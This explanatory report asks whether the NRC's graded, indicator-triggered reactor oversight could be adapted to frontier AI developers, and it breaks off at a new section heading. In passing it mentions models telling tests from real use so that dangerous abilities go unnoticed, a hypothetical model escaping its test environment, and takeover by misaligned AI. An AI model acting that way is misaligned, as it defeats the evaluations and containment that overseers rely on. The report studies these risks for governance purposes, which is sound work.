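# Graded oversight triggered by indicators: from nuclear regulation to frontier AI

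## The question and the background it needs

Under graded oversight, a regulator scrutinizes a company more closely as its safety performance gets worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, has overseen reactors this way since 2000. The plants send it measurements, its inspectors rate the problems they find, and a published table lists what the agency will do at each level of performance. Governments have recently begun to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Could they oversee these developers the way the NRC oversees reactors?

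Every safety regulator has to decide when to look harder at a company and what to do next. It can publish the conditions and consequences in advance or judge each case individually. With published rules, companies know what to expect and officials have less room for favoritism or panic, but the rules cover only what their drafters foresaw. Officials who judge case by case can respond better to surprises, but a company may never learn why it drew scrutiny when a rival did not.

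Timing oversight is unusually hard with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. One way out is to agree beforehand on which evidence will trigger which response, provided that somebody can specify that evidence.

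### What a frontier AI developer does

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer gathers huge amounts of text, images and other data, then trains the model with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

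Next, in post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of task and trains it to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A growing share of recent progress comes from this stage, so tests run before post-training may understate what the finished model can do. The developer then tests for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards against harmful requests and decides whether to release it. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the model.

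Governments worry about two broad kinds of harm from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. At the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. For engineered epidemics or losses of control that have not happened, a regulator has to rely on earlier and weaker signs than the incident counts it can use for cyberattacks.

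Most of those signs are found inside the companies. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that, until shortly before then, governments had learned of new leading models only when a company announced them or chose to notify the government. European and American rules now require more of companies, but governments still depend on them for information. The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its independent scientific panel on AI in July. According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the panel concluded that most countries lack the technical capacity to evaluate frontier models themselves and that safety assurances rely heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold such information.

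Even a fully candid developer has limited knowledge of its model's risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real use. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### Six terms and a restaurant

New York City runs a small graded oversight regime for restaurants, which display their letter grades in their windows. The city's *Food Service Establishment Inspection Procedures* contain nearly everything a reader needs to understand the vocabulary of graded oversight.

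An indicator is a number that a company measures repeatedly and reports to a regulator as a sign of safety performance. A restaurant's indicator could be the temperature of its refrigerated food, if the restaurant logged it every day and sent the log to the city. In New York, inspectors take that reading themselves. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a set response begins. For most cold food in New York it is 41°F, and inspectors record a violation above that temperature. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, reactor indicators have several thresholds, which divide performance into levels ranging from no need for extra oversight to an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

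A finding is a shortcoming that an inspector has documented. If a New York City restaurant has potato salad at 47°F in its display case, the inspector records it as violation 2G. According to OATH, the city's administrative tribunal, the restaurant can challenge any of the inspector's observations at a hearing. The significance rating is the level of risk that the regulator assigns to the finding. New York has five levels. For cold food, one item out of temperature adds 7 points, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10. If the restaurant doesn't correct the problem while the inspector is there, the violation adds 28 points instead, and the inspector must call the office to discuss closure or some other measure.

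Predetermined escalation means responses fixed in advance and triggered by stated conditions. According to the New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*, a restaurant with fewer than 14 violation points gets an A, and its next round of inspection comes in 11 to 13 months. At 14 points or more, the city must schedule a second inspection at least a week later. The next round then comes after five to seven months, or after three to five if the score reached 28. A kitchen with three cold dishes too warm, for 9 points, and one unwashed apple, for 5, reaches 14 and must have a second inspection regardless of the inspector's opinion of the place.

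New York City kept much of its regulatory discretion, meaning its freedom to choose whether and how to respond. It may begin a new round of inspections early when it believes the risk to public health has risen, for instance after complaints or earlier closures. A general clause also lets it carry out any other inspection, or take any other action, that it deems necessary. The schedule therefore sets a minimum for what the city must do, but no maximum. This protects diners from a lax regulator, but the city would have to add a maximum to protect restaurants from an overzealous one.

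### Probabilistic risk assessment

New York's points depend on the type of violation and on how much of it the inspector sees. For reactors the NRC can draw on a calculation. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts and people. In the method that the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes, analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree then traces what follows as each safety system works or fails, and a fault tree breaks each system down to find the combinations of failures that would disable it. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path and add up all the paths that end in damage:

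core damage frequency = sum over all starting events of (how often the event occurs × the probability that core damage follows)

As an invented example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the backup cooling then fails one time in 10,000, this path would damage a core once in 10 million years. The same model helps rate an inspection finding. If an inspector learns that a backup pump was out of order all winter, analysts can rerun the calculation without the pump to see how much the risk rose.

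A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives its answer as a range of values, because the data are imperfect and the plant is more complicated than any model of it. The uncertainty is relatively small for core damage, since engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. It grows as the calculation moves on to the radioactivity released and then to injuries and contaminated land. The NRC developed its first PRAs for power plants in the 1970s and has refined them since. A PRA needs a list of the ways things can go wrong, a failure rate for each part and a map of how the parts connect.

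### Which nuclear comparison?

Writers on AI governance often look to nuclear history, usually that of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four groups: the early years of the atomic age, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group concerns the NRC's work.

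The treaties work on a different principle. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarizes it, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the states that have them agree to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with recipients that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The parties are governments, and the fear is that one of them will secretly build a weapon. A power-plant regulator has legal power over the companies on its territory and mostly fears accidents. Belfield treats domestic regulation, an "IAEA for AI" and a treaty on advanced chips as separate institutions that could support each other. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) separates regulation and treaties more sharply. It compares reactor meltdowns to a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals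 its makers did not intend, and expressly sets aside any parallel between the arms races.

Hatz finds the literature on domestic regulation "quite optimistic". The works in this group treat the NRC and its aviation counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration, as possible blueprints, and several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate. They recommend oversight from a model's development through its deployment, and deep technical expertise inside the regulator. Some propose letting private auditors examine a company's governance and security under public supervision, while reserving safety-critical tests of models for public bodies. In one of the works reviewed, Wasil and colleagues propose requiring developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds, a principle they take from nuclear safety. These findings come from about seven of the 43 works.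 Hatz's account of them covers agencies, thresholds, audits, liability and incident reporting, but not the NRC's graded response to plants already in operation.

The review also records many doubts. AI is software, with no fissile material to track, and it changes far faster than reactors do. Private companies dominate it, and governments share no view of the danger like the one that formed after Hiroshima. Several of these objections weigh most against treaties, since a national regulator can inspect a domestic company without a rival state's consent. But the speed of change and the opacity of the models are as much a problem for domestic regulators as for diplomats. Opacity is central to *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025), which argues that nobody can directly analyze, specify or audit a deep-learning system against regulations, because its behavior emerges from training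 instead of design. The paper still credits the expert-agency model with success in aviation and nuclear power, and proposes adapting it for AI.

Hatz replies to the skeptics that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what will not work, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. That is a fair defense of reading nuclear history, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to borrow a working procedure, since Hatz grants that direct transfer requires a closer similarity than these other uses do.

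Nuclear history raises two further complications. The first is that the NRC did not make American reactors safer alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, centered on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a membership body that works mostly through peer pressure and whose inspections now affect what plants pay for insurance. The institute once engineered the firing of a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damning information to the NRC. A country that copied only the public regulator would therefore miss part of the arrangement, and it is hard to say how much of the safety record is due to the regulator. The second is a lesson that *Catastrophic Liability* draws from the nuclear case, that rules should reward real engagement with emerging risks over superficial compliance with predetermined procedures.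 That lesson concerns procedures companies follow, whereas predetermined escalation binds the regulator. Still, a company that knows exactly where the thresholds lie can learn to keep its indicators within them while neglecting the hazard.

### The four parts of the method

The NRC's method combines reporting, rating, baselines and fixed responses, and a regulator could adopt some of these without the rest. Its public brochure, *Reactor Oversight Process*, covers all four.

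Reporting is how companies give indicators to the regulator. Each quarter, every plant sends in figures such as its number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors check them for accuracy. An AI regulator would have to decide which figures to ask for and how to verify them.

Rating a finding means assigning it a level of risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a scale that runs from Green, for very low significance, through White and Yellow to Red, and much of it is based on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). If an AI regulator learned that a model had escaped the sealed environment where its developer was testing it, the regulator would need a way to rate how serious that was, and to reach the same rating if the same thing happened at another company.

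A baseline is the performance expected of a company running normally. Baselines are easy to overlook because nuclear regulation already has them. When an indicator turns White, the plant has left the expected range, so someone must already know what that range is. The brochure's map shows 100 licensed reactors, all doing much the same job year after year. For frontier AI, Belfield counted five to ten of the biggest companies as the ones that matter.

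Fixed responses make the scheme predictable because the NRC published beforehand how much more inspection follows a worse rating. Other regulators use an approach called the enforcement pyramid, moving from persuasion to sanctions when a firm does not cooperate. New York's restaurant inspections have fixed responses based on a list of points, without any reports from the restaurants. An unfair rating there, however, means an extra visit and perhaps a worse letter in the window. If the fixed response were an order to withhold a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, both the developer and a court would want to know what the rating was based on.

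## The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process

In the 1990s, the NRC graded plants under a program called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Critics considered the grades inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The agency's fines also had little force. The NRC's *ROP Framework* acknowledges that they often came long after the violation and cost a company much less than the repairs.

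On April 1, 2000, the NRC replaced this program with the Reactor Oversight Process, which lists the agency's responses in a published table called the Action Matrix. The NRC sorts what it monitors into seven areas, or "cornerstones": events that could start an accident, the systems that would stop one, the barriers that hold radioactive material in, emergency preparedness, radiation doses to the public, radiation doses to workers, and security.

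### What the plants report

The plants send in their figures about three weeks after each quarter ends. The NRC publishes sixteen indicators for each reactor and withholds the details of a seventeenth, on security, so as not to help an attacker. One of the simplest counts scrams, the rapid shutdowns that stop a reactor's chain reaction. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

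indicator = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor ran in those quarters

Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. The indicator turns White above 3, Yellow above 6 and Red above 25. A reactor with three scrams in 7,000 hours scores 3.0 and stays Green, but one with three scrams in 6,000 hours scores 3.5 and turns White. Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which had three scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal that year. The NRC moved it into the second performance category, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

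Other indicators measure quite different things. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators*.

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | above 3 | above 6 | above 25 |
| Unreliability of a safety system such as emergency power, as added core damage frequency per year | above 1 in 1 million | above 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
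| Leakage of cooling water, as a share of the license limit | above 50% | above 100% | none |
| Correct and timely decisions in emergency drills | below 90% | below 70% | none |

The NRC based the White threshold for scrams on the record of the whole fleet, and the Yellow and Red thresholds on risk models. It set no Red threshold for several indicators because its staff could not tie them to a risk calculation. Leakage has no Red threshold because a plant that exceeds the leakage limit in its license has to shut down soon anyway.

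Some industry representatives warned that the scram indicator could lead to unsafe decisions, because operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if the scram would count against the plant. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams that the original caught, and kept the original.

The emergency drill indicator measures how often staff classify an emergency correctly, notify the authorities in time and recommend the right protective measures. A plant could have scored well by coaching the same small team every year, so the NRC added an indicator for the share of emergency staff who take part in drills. A company can still raise a poor score by holding more drills. The NRC worried about this at first, then decided it was an advantage because the aim was for staff to get more practice.

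A plant cannot clear a White indicator by waiting for the number to improve. If the number returns to Green, the NRC opens a White finding and keeps it open until the plant passes a supplemental inspection, an extra inspection triggered by a rating worse than Green.

### Inspection at every plant

Every plant receives baseline inspections, however well it performs. Inspectors examine what the indicators miss, check the accuracy of the reported figures, and review how well the company finds and fixes its own problems. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each site to watch the work day to day, and specialists from its regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

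The NRC never expected the indicators to be enough on their own. Before it introduced them, its staff tested them on 17 reactors that the agency's managers had rated superior, average, declining or in need of close watching. The indicators generally separated the best reactors from the worst but were less good at distinguishing those in between. Some of the poorly rated reactors had design faults or other weaknesses that no valid indicator measured, and the NRC relied on its inspectors to find those.

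### How a finding gets its color

Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter on rating findings, a finding is a mistake by the company, not the equipment failure it causes. If a pump breaks because of an inadequate maintenance procedure, the finding is the inadequate procedure. If the pump fails by chance, the NRC treats the failure as part of the plant's ordinary risk and gives it no color.

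The inspector first decides whether the mistake is more than minor, then checks it against the criteria for Green. If it does not clearly meet them, a board of NRC managers normally agrees on what went wrong, and risk analysts estimate how much danger the mistake added. An experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training to do this work, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021). A review panel then proposes a color. The company can argue its case at a public conference or in writing before the panel makes its final decision. It may be able to appeal afterwards, but the finding counts against the plant in the meantime.

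The NRC aims to issue the final rating within 255 days of identifying the problem, so the supplemental inspection may begin more than eight months after the problem was identified. To limit the distortion from this delay, the NRC backdates the rating to the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the company.

The color of a reactor safety finding depends on how much the mistake raised the core damage frequency or the frequency of a large early release. A large early release is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave.

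| Color | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added frequency of a large early release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1 million | up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

The NRC rates some other findings, such as those on security, with flowcharts and expert judgment.

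Suppose that a backup pump is out of order for 30 days because of an inadequate maintenance procedure, and that the plant's core damage frequency is 9 in 100,000 per year higher while the pump is out. The analysts average the higher frequency and the normal one over the year, weighting each by the time the plant spent at it, and then subtract the normal frequency. The normal frequency cancels out, which leaves:

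added core damage frequency = 9 in 100,000 × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 7.4 in 1 million per year

The result lies between 1 and 10 in a million, so the finding is White.

The length of the failure matters as much as the importance of the pump. With the same pump, a failure of up to four days would be Green, one of five to 40 days White, and one of 41 days or more Yellow. A full year without the pump would add 9 in 100,000 to the risk of core damage, just short of Red. Time spent on repairs counts toward the length of the failure. A company therefore gains by finding a fault early, and a dispute over the day the pump stopped working could decide the color.

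The NRC treats such a risk estimate as approximate. Its guidance warns that inspectors who lack training in risk models tend to use them as a "black box". Each color covers a tenfold range partly to absorb errors in the assumptions, and the review panel also weighs evidence that the model leaves out. The wide range helps less near a boundary, where a small change in one assumption can move the finding to another color.

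Analysts also rate each finding separately. If two pumps fail in the same month because of unrelated mistakes, analysts rate each failure as though the other pump were working, although losing both may put the plant in far more danger than either rating indicates. The NRC relies on the Action Matrix to combine separate findings.

### The Action Matrix

The Action Matrix appears in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter the agency last revised in May 2026. The matrix has five columns, and the number and color of a plant's ratings determine its placement in the first four.

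| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All ratings Green, apart from White findings that the plant identified itself | Baseline only | The company corrects its own problems |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other Whites | Baseline, plus a supplemental inspection that reviews the company's analysis of the causes | A mid-level NRC manager meets the company |
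| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow | Baseline, plus a broader supplemental inspection in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends | The head of the NRC region meets senior company managers |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Baseline, plus the widest supplemental inspection, including the plant's safety culture | The company makes written commitments to improve and normally meets the Commission within six months. The NRC considers orders, up to a shutdown |
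| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely | A separate procedure for plants that are shut down | The NRC orders a shutdown |

The Commission consists of the commissioners who head the agency. Safety culture is, roughly, how seriously people at the plant take safety, including whether employees feel free to raise concerns.

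For most of the table, the fixed response to poor performance is more inspection. The company must work out what caused the problem, and the NRC then checks whether the company's explanation and repairs are good enough. The agency now generally reserves fines for offenses such as willfully misreporting required information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

The NRC's responses become less automatic as a plant's performance worsens. A White or Yellow rating determines the type of supplemental inspection. In Column 4 the NRC must also send a letter recording the company's commitments, but it only has to consider stronger measures, such as an order. The NRC places a plant in Column 5 based on signs such as repeated serious violations or a pattern of failing to fix known problems, not on a color rating. It expects, but does not require, that the plant will have been in Column 4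 first. The matrix therefore sets out in advance when the NRC will inspect a plant more closely, but leaves the decision to close one to the agency's judgment.

Plants move back toward Column 1 only when they have satisfied the inspectors. A company in Column 4 must also fulfill the commitments in the letter, even if all its original findings have been closed. The NRC wants evidence of real improvement, which in its experience usually takes more than several quarters. It can keep some extra oversight in place for up to two years afterwards.

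Most reactors stay in the first column throughout a given year. For 2025, the NRC (2026) reported 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1 and five in Column 2. The year before, 85 of 94 were in Column 1 and nine in Column 2 (NRC, 2025). No reactor was in the three most serious columns in either year. A well-run industry would produce this result, but so would thresholds that caught too little, and therefore the tally alone cannot show that the process works.

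### Departing from the matrix

The NRC may depart from the matrix in rare cases, for instance when an unforeseen kind of finding would bring a plant far too much or too little attention. The regional office writes a memorandum setting out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the response the office proposes instead, and its reasons. The head of the NRC's reactor office must agree, and the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, must approve. The executive director informs the Commission. The NRC then sends the memorandum to the company and publishes it, and the staff consider whether the guidance should change in light of the case.

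A deviation can make the NRC's response stricter or milder, but it cannot move the plant to another column. The public therefore sees both the column that the ratings produced and the official reasons for responding differently. New York City's restaurant rules let officials take any other action they deem necessary, and the NRC's manual similarly does not limit what the agency may do under the Atomic Energy Act. Unlike New York's officials, however, an NRC official who wants to depart from the matrix has to persuade superiors and explain the decision in public.

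The NRC can use some discretion without such approval. It can widen a supplemental inspection if the company does not take the actions set out in the matrix. It can also inspect after an unusual event at a plant whose ratings are all Green. It uses its older enforcement policy for deliberate violations, interference with its oversight, and violations that caused actual harm, because a risk calculation does not capture what is wrong with them. For example, lying to an inspector may not increase the calculated core damage frequency.

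### The 2026 revisions

In 2026 the NRC made its largest changes to the process since 2000. Congress had told it in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to look for ways to improve its oversight, and the president had ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

Under a January decision by the Commission (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), a White finding that the plant identifies itself no longer counts in the matrix, although inspectors still follow it up. The backup pump fault adds the same risk, 7.4 in a million, whoever discovers it. But the plant goes to Column 2 and receives a supplemental inspection if an NRC inspector discovers it, and stays in Column 1 if its own engineers do.

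There is a good argument for treating problems that a company identifies itself more leniently, because a company that expects trouble for every fault it reports has less reason to look for faults. The NRC had long made a similar exception for old design errors that a company finds in a voluntary review, to encourage such reviews. The drawback is that a plant's column is now a weaker indicator of its risk. The policy also depends heavily on what counts as identifying a problem, which the Commission told its staff to define clearly. Yellow and Red findings still count, whoever discovers them.

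The Commission also decided that several Whites would no longer put a plant in Column 3. Three faults like the one in the pump, each caused by an unrelated mistake, would together add about 22 in a million to the core damage frequency. If a single mistake had caused all three, the NRC would rate them together, probably as Yellow or worse, and the plant would go to Column 3. As three separate Whites, they now leave it in Column 2. The company must still analyze Whites in the same cornerstone together, and inspectors review the analysis. But the NRC's method of rating findings one at a time relied on the matrix to account for their combined risk, and the matrix now does this much less for Whites.

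The third change is a cut in baseline inspection. On March 25 the Commission approved revisions that, with other recent and proposed changes, reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The staff paper gives a starting point of 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, down from about 2,165 in 2000. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports a new total of 1,245 hours.

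Security inspection falls by about half, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The plants will also conduct the mock attacks that test their guards, though an NRC official told the trade magazine Nuclear News that the agency was not giving up all control of the exercises (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

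The staff justified the cut in baseline hours with 25 years of data. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that could have led toward core damage) fell by about 60% over the period. Since 2020, scrams have occurred at roughly half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings and indicators worse than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before.

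The scram count is the most persuasive of the three trends because a scram is hard to overlook or reinterpret. The number of findings depends partly on how thoroughly inspectors look and where the NRC sets its thresholds. The staff attribute some of the fall in findings to revised security thresholds, and much of it to equipment changes that made any single failure less dangerous. All three trends come from years of fuller inspection, so they cannot show how plants will perform with 38% less inspection.

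The NRC's staff originally planned to improve the indicators first and then drop the inspections that better indicators made unnecessary. After meetings with the industry, which argued that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed, the staff concluded that overhauling the indicators would not bring the expected benefits. They went ahead with the inspection cuts and left the indicators for case-by-case review.

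The Commission also tightened the criteria for recording the least serious problems, so inspectors will document fewer Green findings, although companies must still correct every violation. At least one staff member formally disagreed with this change. The NRC counts Green findings to detect wider weaknesses. For example, the agency treats twenty findings linked to human performance within a year as a pattern and follows up. With fewer recorded findings, the same weakness might not reach that threshold. In January the Commission had already asked the staff to reconsider how they set these thresholds.

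### Davis-Besse, 2002

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had operated under the new process for almost two years when, during a shutdown in early 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity in the steel. The vessel is the thick steel container that holds the reactor core. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of the lid over several years. At that spot, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, still did so. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the core from melting.

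The plant's indicators had looked good throughout. Corrosion of this kind causes no scrams until the metal fails. The leakage indicator turns White only when leakage reaches half the license limit, and the cracks leaked far less than that.

Other evidence included boric acid that had accumulated on the lid and rust particles that had clogged filters in the building around the reactor. In 2001 the NRC learned that similar plants had cracked nozzles, and its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant did not find the cavity either. The NRC later rated the finding Red, and the reactor did not restart until 2004.

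The designers of the process had anticipated this type of failure, though not this specific one. The NRC expects that a small number of serious events will occur with little or no warning from the indicators, and that inspectors will then establish the cause. Davis-Besse had been one of the four reactors rated "average" in the original test of the indicators, the group in which they discriminated least well. The NRC's expectation is realistic about what indicators can do, but it offers little reassurance when they miss a problem as serious as a hole in a reactor vessel.

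In response, the NRC revised the assessment chapter in December 2004 to act on a recommendation from its Davis-Besse task force about using independent assessments of plants. In 2006 it also gave more weight to safety culture, so a company in Column 3 now has to examine whether its culture contributed to the problem, and the NRC expects outsiders to assess the culture of a plant in Column 4. These reforms help after a plant has received a bad rating. A plant like Davis-Besse before 2002, with good indicators and no serious findings, would still be in Column 1 until someone inspected the metal under the boric acid.

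### What the process depends on

The pump's White rating depends on a single number, the extra 9 in 100,000 per year, which only a mature PRA can supply. The NRC has a risk model for each plant, analysts trained to use it, and a rule that they must understand why two models disagree before choosing between them. Without the model, the agency could still judge a missing backup pump to be bad, but it would have no way to rate 40 days without it White and 41 days Yellow.

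The process also depends on having many similar reactors. The NRC oversees 95, all large and water-cooled, so it can tell what normal performance looks like and which plants depart from it. Even among these reactors, the same indicator value can correspond to quite different risks at different plants, so the NRC replaced its older measures of safety-system availability with an index that takes more account of risk. It is developing a separate oversight program for the next generation of reactors and has not yet decided whether those sites need resident inspectors.

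Both the models and the thresholds are based on decades of operating data. When the NRC designed the process in the late 1990s, the industry had about four decades of experience. The agency could draw on years of records of scrams, equipment failures and emergency drills, and on its managers' judgments of which plants were good and bad. It has since collected another 25 years of data under largely stable definitions, which made it possible to measure a 60% fall in accident precursors.

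Finally, the NRC depends on having its own people inside the plants. Resident inspectors see work that no indicator measures, and baseline inspections verify the figures companies report. When the staff planned the 2026 cuts, they treated two resident inspectors at every site as fixed and looked for savings elsewhere. Keeping those posts filled takes continuing effort. Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their staffing in 2025, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The agency also rated itself Red on completing that year's baseline inspections, which it blamed on the federal government shutdown.

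## Responsive regulation: escalating according to how the firm behaves

A regulator without the NRC's risk models and operating data can still see whether a company answers questions, admits mistakes and makes the repairs it promised. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) based a theory of enforcement on this kind of evidence. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had spent years studying how coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes deal with their inspectors.

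### Persuasion first

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and escalates to sanctions when a firm does not cooperate. In their main example, a regulator that cannot persuade a firm sends a warning letter. If the firm still refuses, the regulator imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it. The regulator returns to milder measures when the firm begins to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because they expect most enforcement to happen at the bottom.

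Responsive regulators start with persuasion partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. Mine inspectors who prosecute first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also offends managers who meant to comply, which leads them to look for loopholes. Inspectors who use friendly persuasion also learn more. In the American and Australian nursing homes that Braithwaite studied, at least one staff member tipped off the inspectors during nearly every inspection.

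Persuasion alone would fail with firms that care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles concluded that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

The threat has to be one the regulator could realistically carry out. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it will almost never use that power, and the stations know it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want several rungs of increasing severity as well as a severe top. They predict that the harsher the top rung, the less often the regulator will need any of the upper ones. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that some, including the central bank, had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and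 Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It begins with self-regulation and moves up to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules and the regulator approves and enforces them. The next level is detailed government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top level is the same rules with automatic punishment. Automatic punishment shows commitment because the regulator cannot back down, but it makes regulation rigid and hostile, so they would rather threaten an industry with it than use it. The NRC, by contrast, can use fixed responses every day because most of them are inspections.

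### Why cooperation can pay

The argument for starting gently and then retaliating also has a mathematical form. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modeled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

Scholz drew on two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and its regulator agreed on changes to production that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, and at a much lower cost. In the other, they fought in court for years, and the firm then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as little as it could. Scholz made rough estimates for these two outcomes and invented figures for the other two. Each cell below gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the agency wants to maximize, and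 the yearly cost to the firm.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. Both therefore choose the bottom right cell, although both would prefer the top left.

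Repeated meetings change the calculation if the agency plays tit-for-tat. It stays flexible until the firm evades, is strict the next year, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. A firm that evades for one year and then complies saves $1 million in the first year. In the second year it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight the firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's, including the chance that it will not meet the regulator again:

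weight at which evading stops paying = saving this year ÷ extra cost next year = $1 million ÷ $2 million = one half

A firm does better financially by complying if it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. The break-even point is the same for a firm that plans to evade forever, because it saves $1 million once and then pays $1 million extra every year. A firm that doubts it will ever see the inspector again does better financially by cheating.

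The same calculation shows why the threat must be credible. If the firm expects the agency to follow through only half the time, the expected extra cost falls to $1 million. Evading is then the better choice for any firm that cares even slightly less about next year than about this one. If heavier sanctions instead added $3 million to both costs in the strict column, the extra cost would be $5 million, and a weight on next year of more than one fifth would be enough to deter evasion.

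The agency can also betray the firm. It might accept the firm's cheaper method and later demand the scrubber too, and the firm would then pay $4 million. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a well-publicized catastrophe tend to crack down on all firms, even cooperative ones. A firm that expects this has less reason to volunteer anything beforehand.

### A cooperative company with a serious fault

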